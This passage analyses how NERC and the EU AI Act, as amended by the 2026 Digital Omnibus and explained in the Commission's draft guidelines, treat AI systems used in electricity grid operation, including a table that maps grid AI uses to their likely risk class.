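NERC has been encouraging about artificial intelligence. Its *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, a response to a US Department of Energy request that followed the October 2023 executive order on AI, concentrated on potential benefits for reliability. NERC's recent rule-making concerns AI as a consumer of electricity. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reported in October that proposed standards would cover computing loads of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kilovolts or above. NERC's board and federal regulators still had to approve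 them.

### The European Union's high-risk class

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems that serve as safety components in the supply of electricity as high-risk. It allows them if providers manage risks, document and test the systems, and design them so that people can oversee and stop them. The Act does not require a person to approve each action, so a high-risk controller could lawfully have emergency authority. It excludes schemes that follow only rules written by people, so it would cover a learned tool that arms a hand-programmed scheme but not the scheme itself.

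*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems that serve only optimisation or convenience do not qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A controller meant to prevent blackouts would be hard to describe as serving only optimisation.

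According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the law firm McCann FitzGerald's summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines, the high-risk class also requires that the organisation using the system be a designated "critical entity" under a separate directive. The same controller could therefore be high-risk at a national transmission operator but not at a small distribution company.

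European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of official examples, helps to place the four levels:

| Use of AI on the grid | Likely class | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Warns the control room of a possible outage, as one safeguard among several | Not high-risk | Commission example |
| Detects anomalies for a human operator to check | Not high-risk | Commission example |
| Detects anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | High-risk | Commission example |
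| Arms a special protection scheme | Probably high-risk | Draft guidelines cover control of another safety system |
| Orders load shedding itself | Almost certainly high-risk | Definition of a safety component |

The second and third rows are difficult to tell apart because a tool that flags an anomaly for an operator is usually supporting a decision about grid stability. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) are clearer about a related exemption for merely preparatory tasks. Software that supplies general background information can use the exemption, but software that produces a specific recommendation for a particular case cannot. An advisory tool that recommends shedding 300 MW in a named district would therefore not qualify.

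The Commission justifies leaving warning tools out of the class on the grounds that a false warning creates no outage, but this overlooks missed warnings. In 2003, FirstEnergy's alarms failed and did not warn its operators. If a control room comes to rely on a learned warning system, a missed warning could do as much harm as a wrong order.

The guidelines are not binding. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance-software company, reported that the Commission had extended its consultation to 23 July 2026 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

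The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties for electricity from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems that enter service before then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A learned controller would need retraining as lines and power stations change, so its exemption may depend on whether regulators treat retraining as a significant design change.
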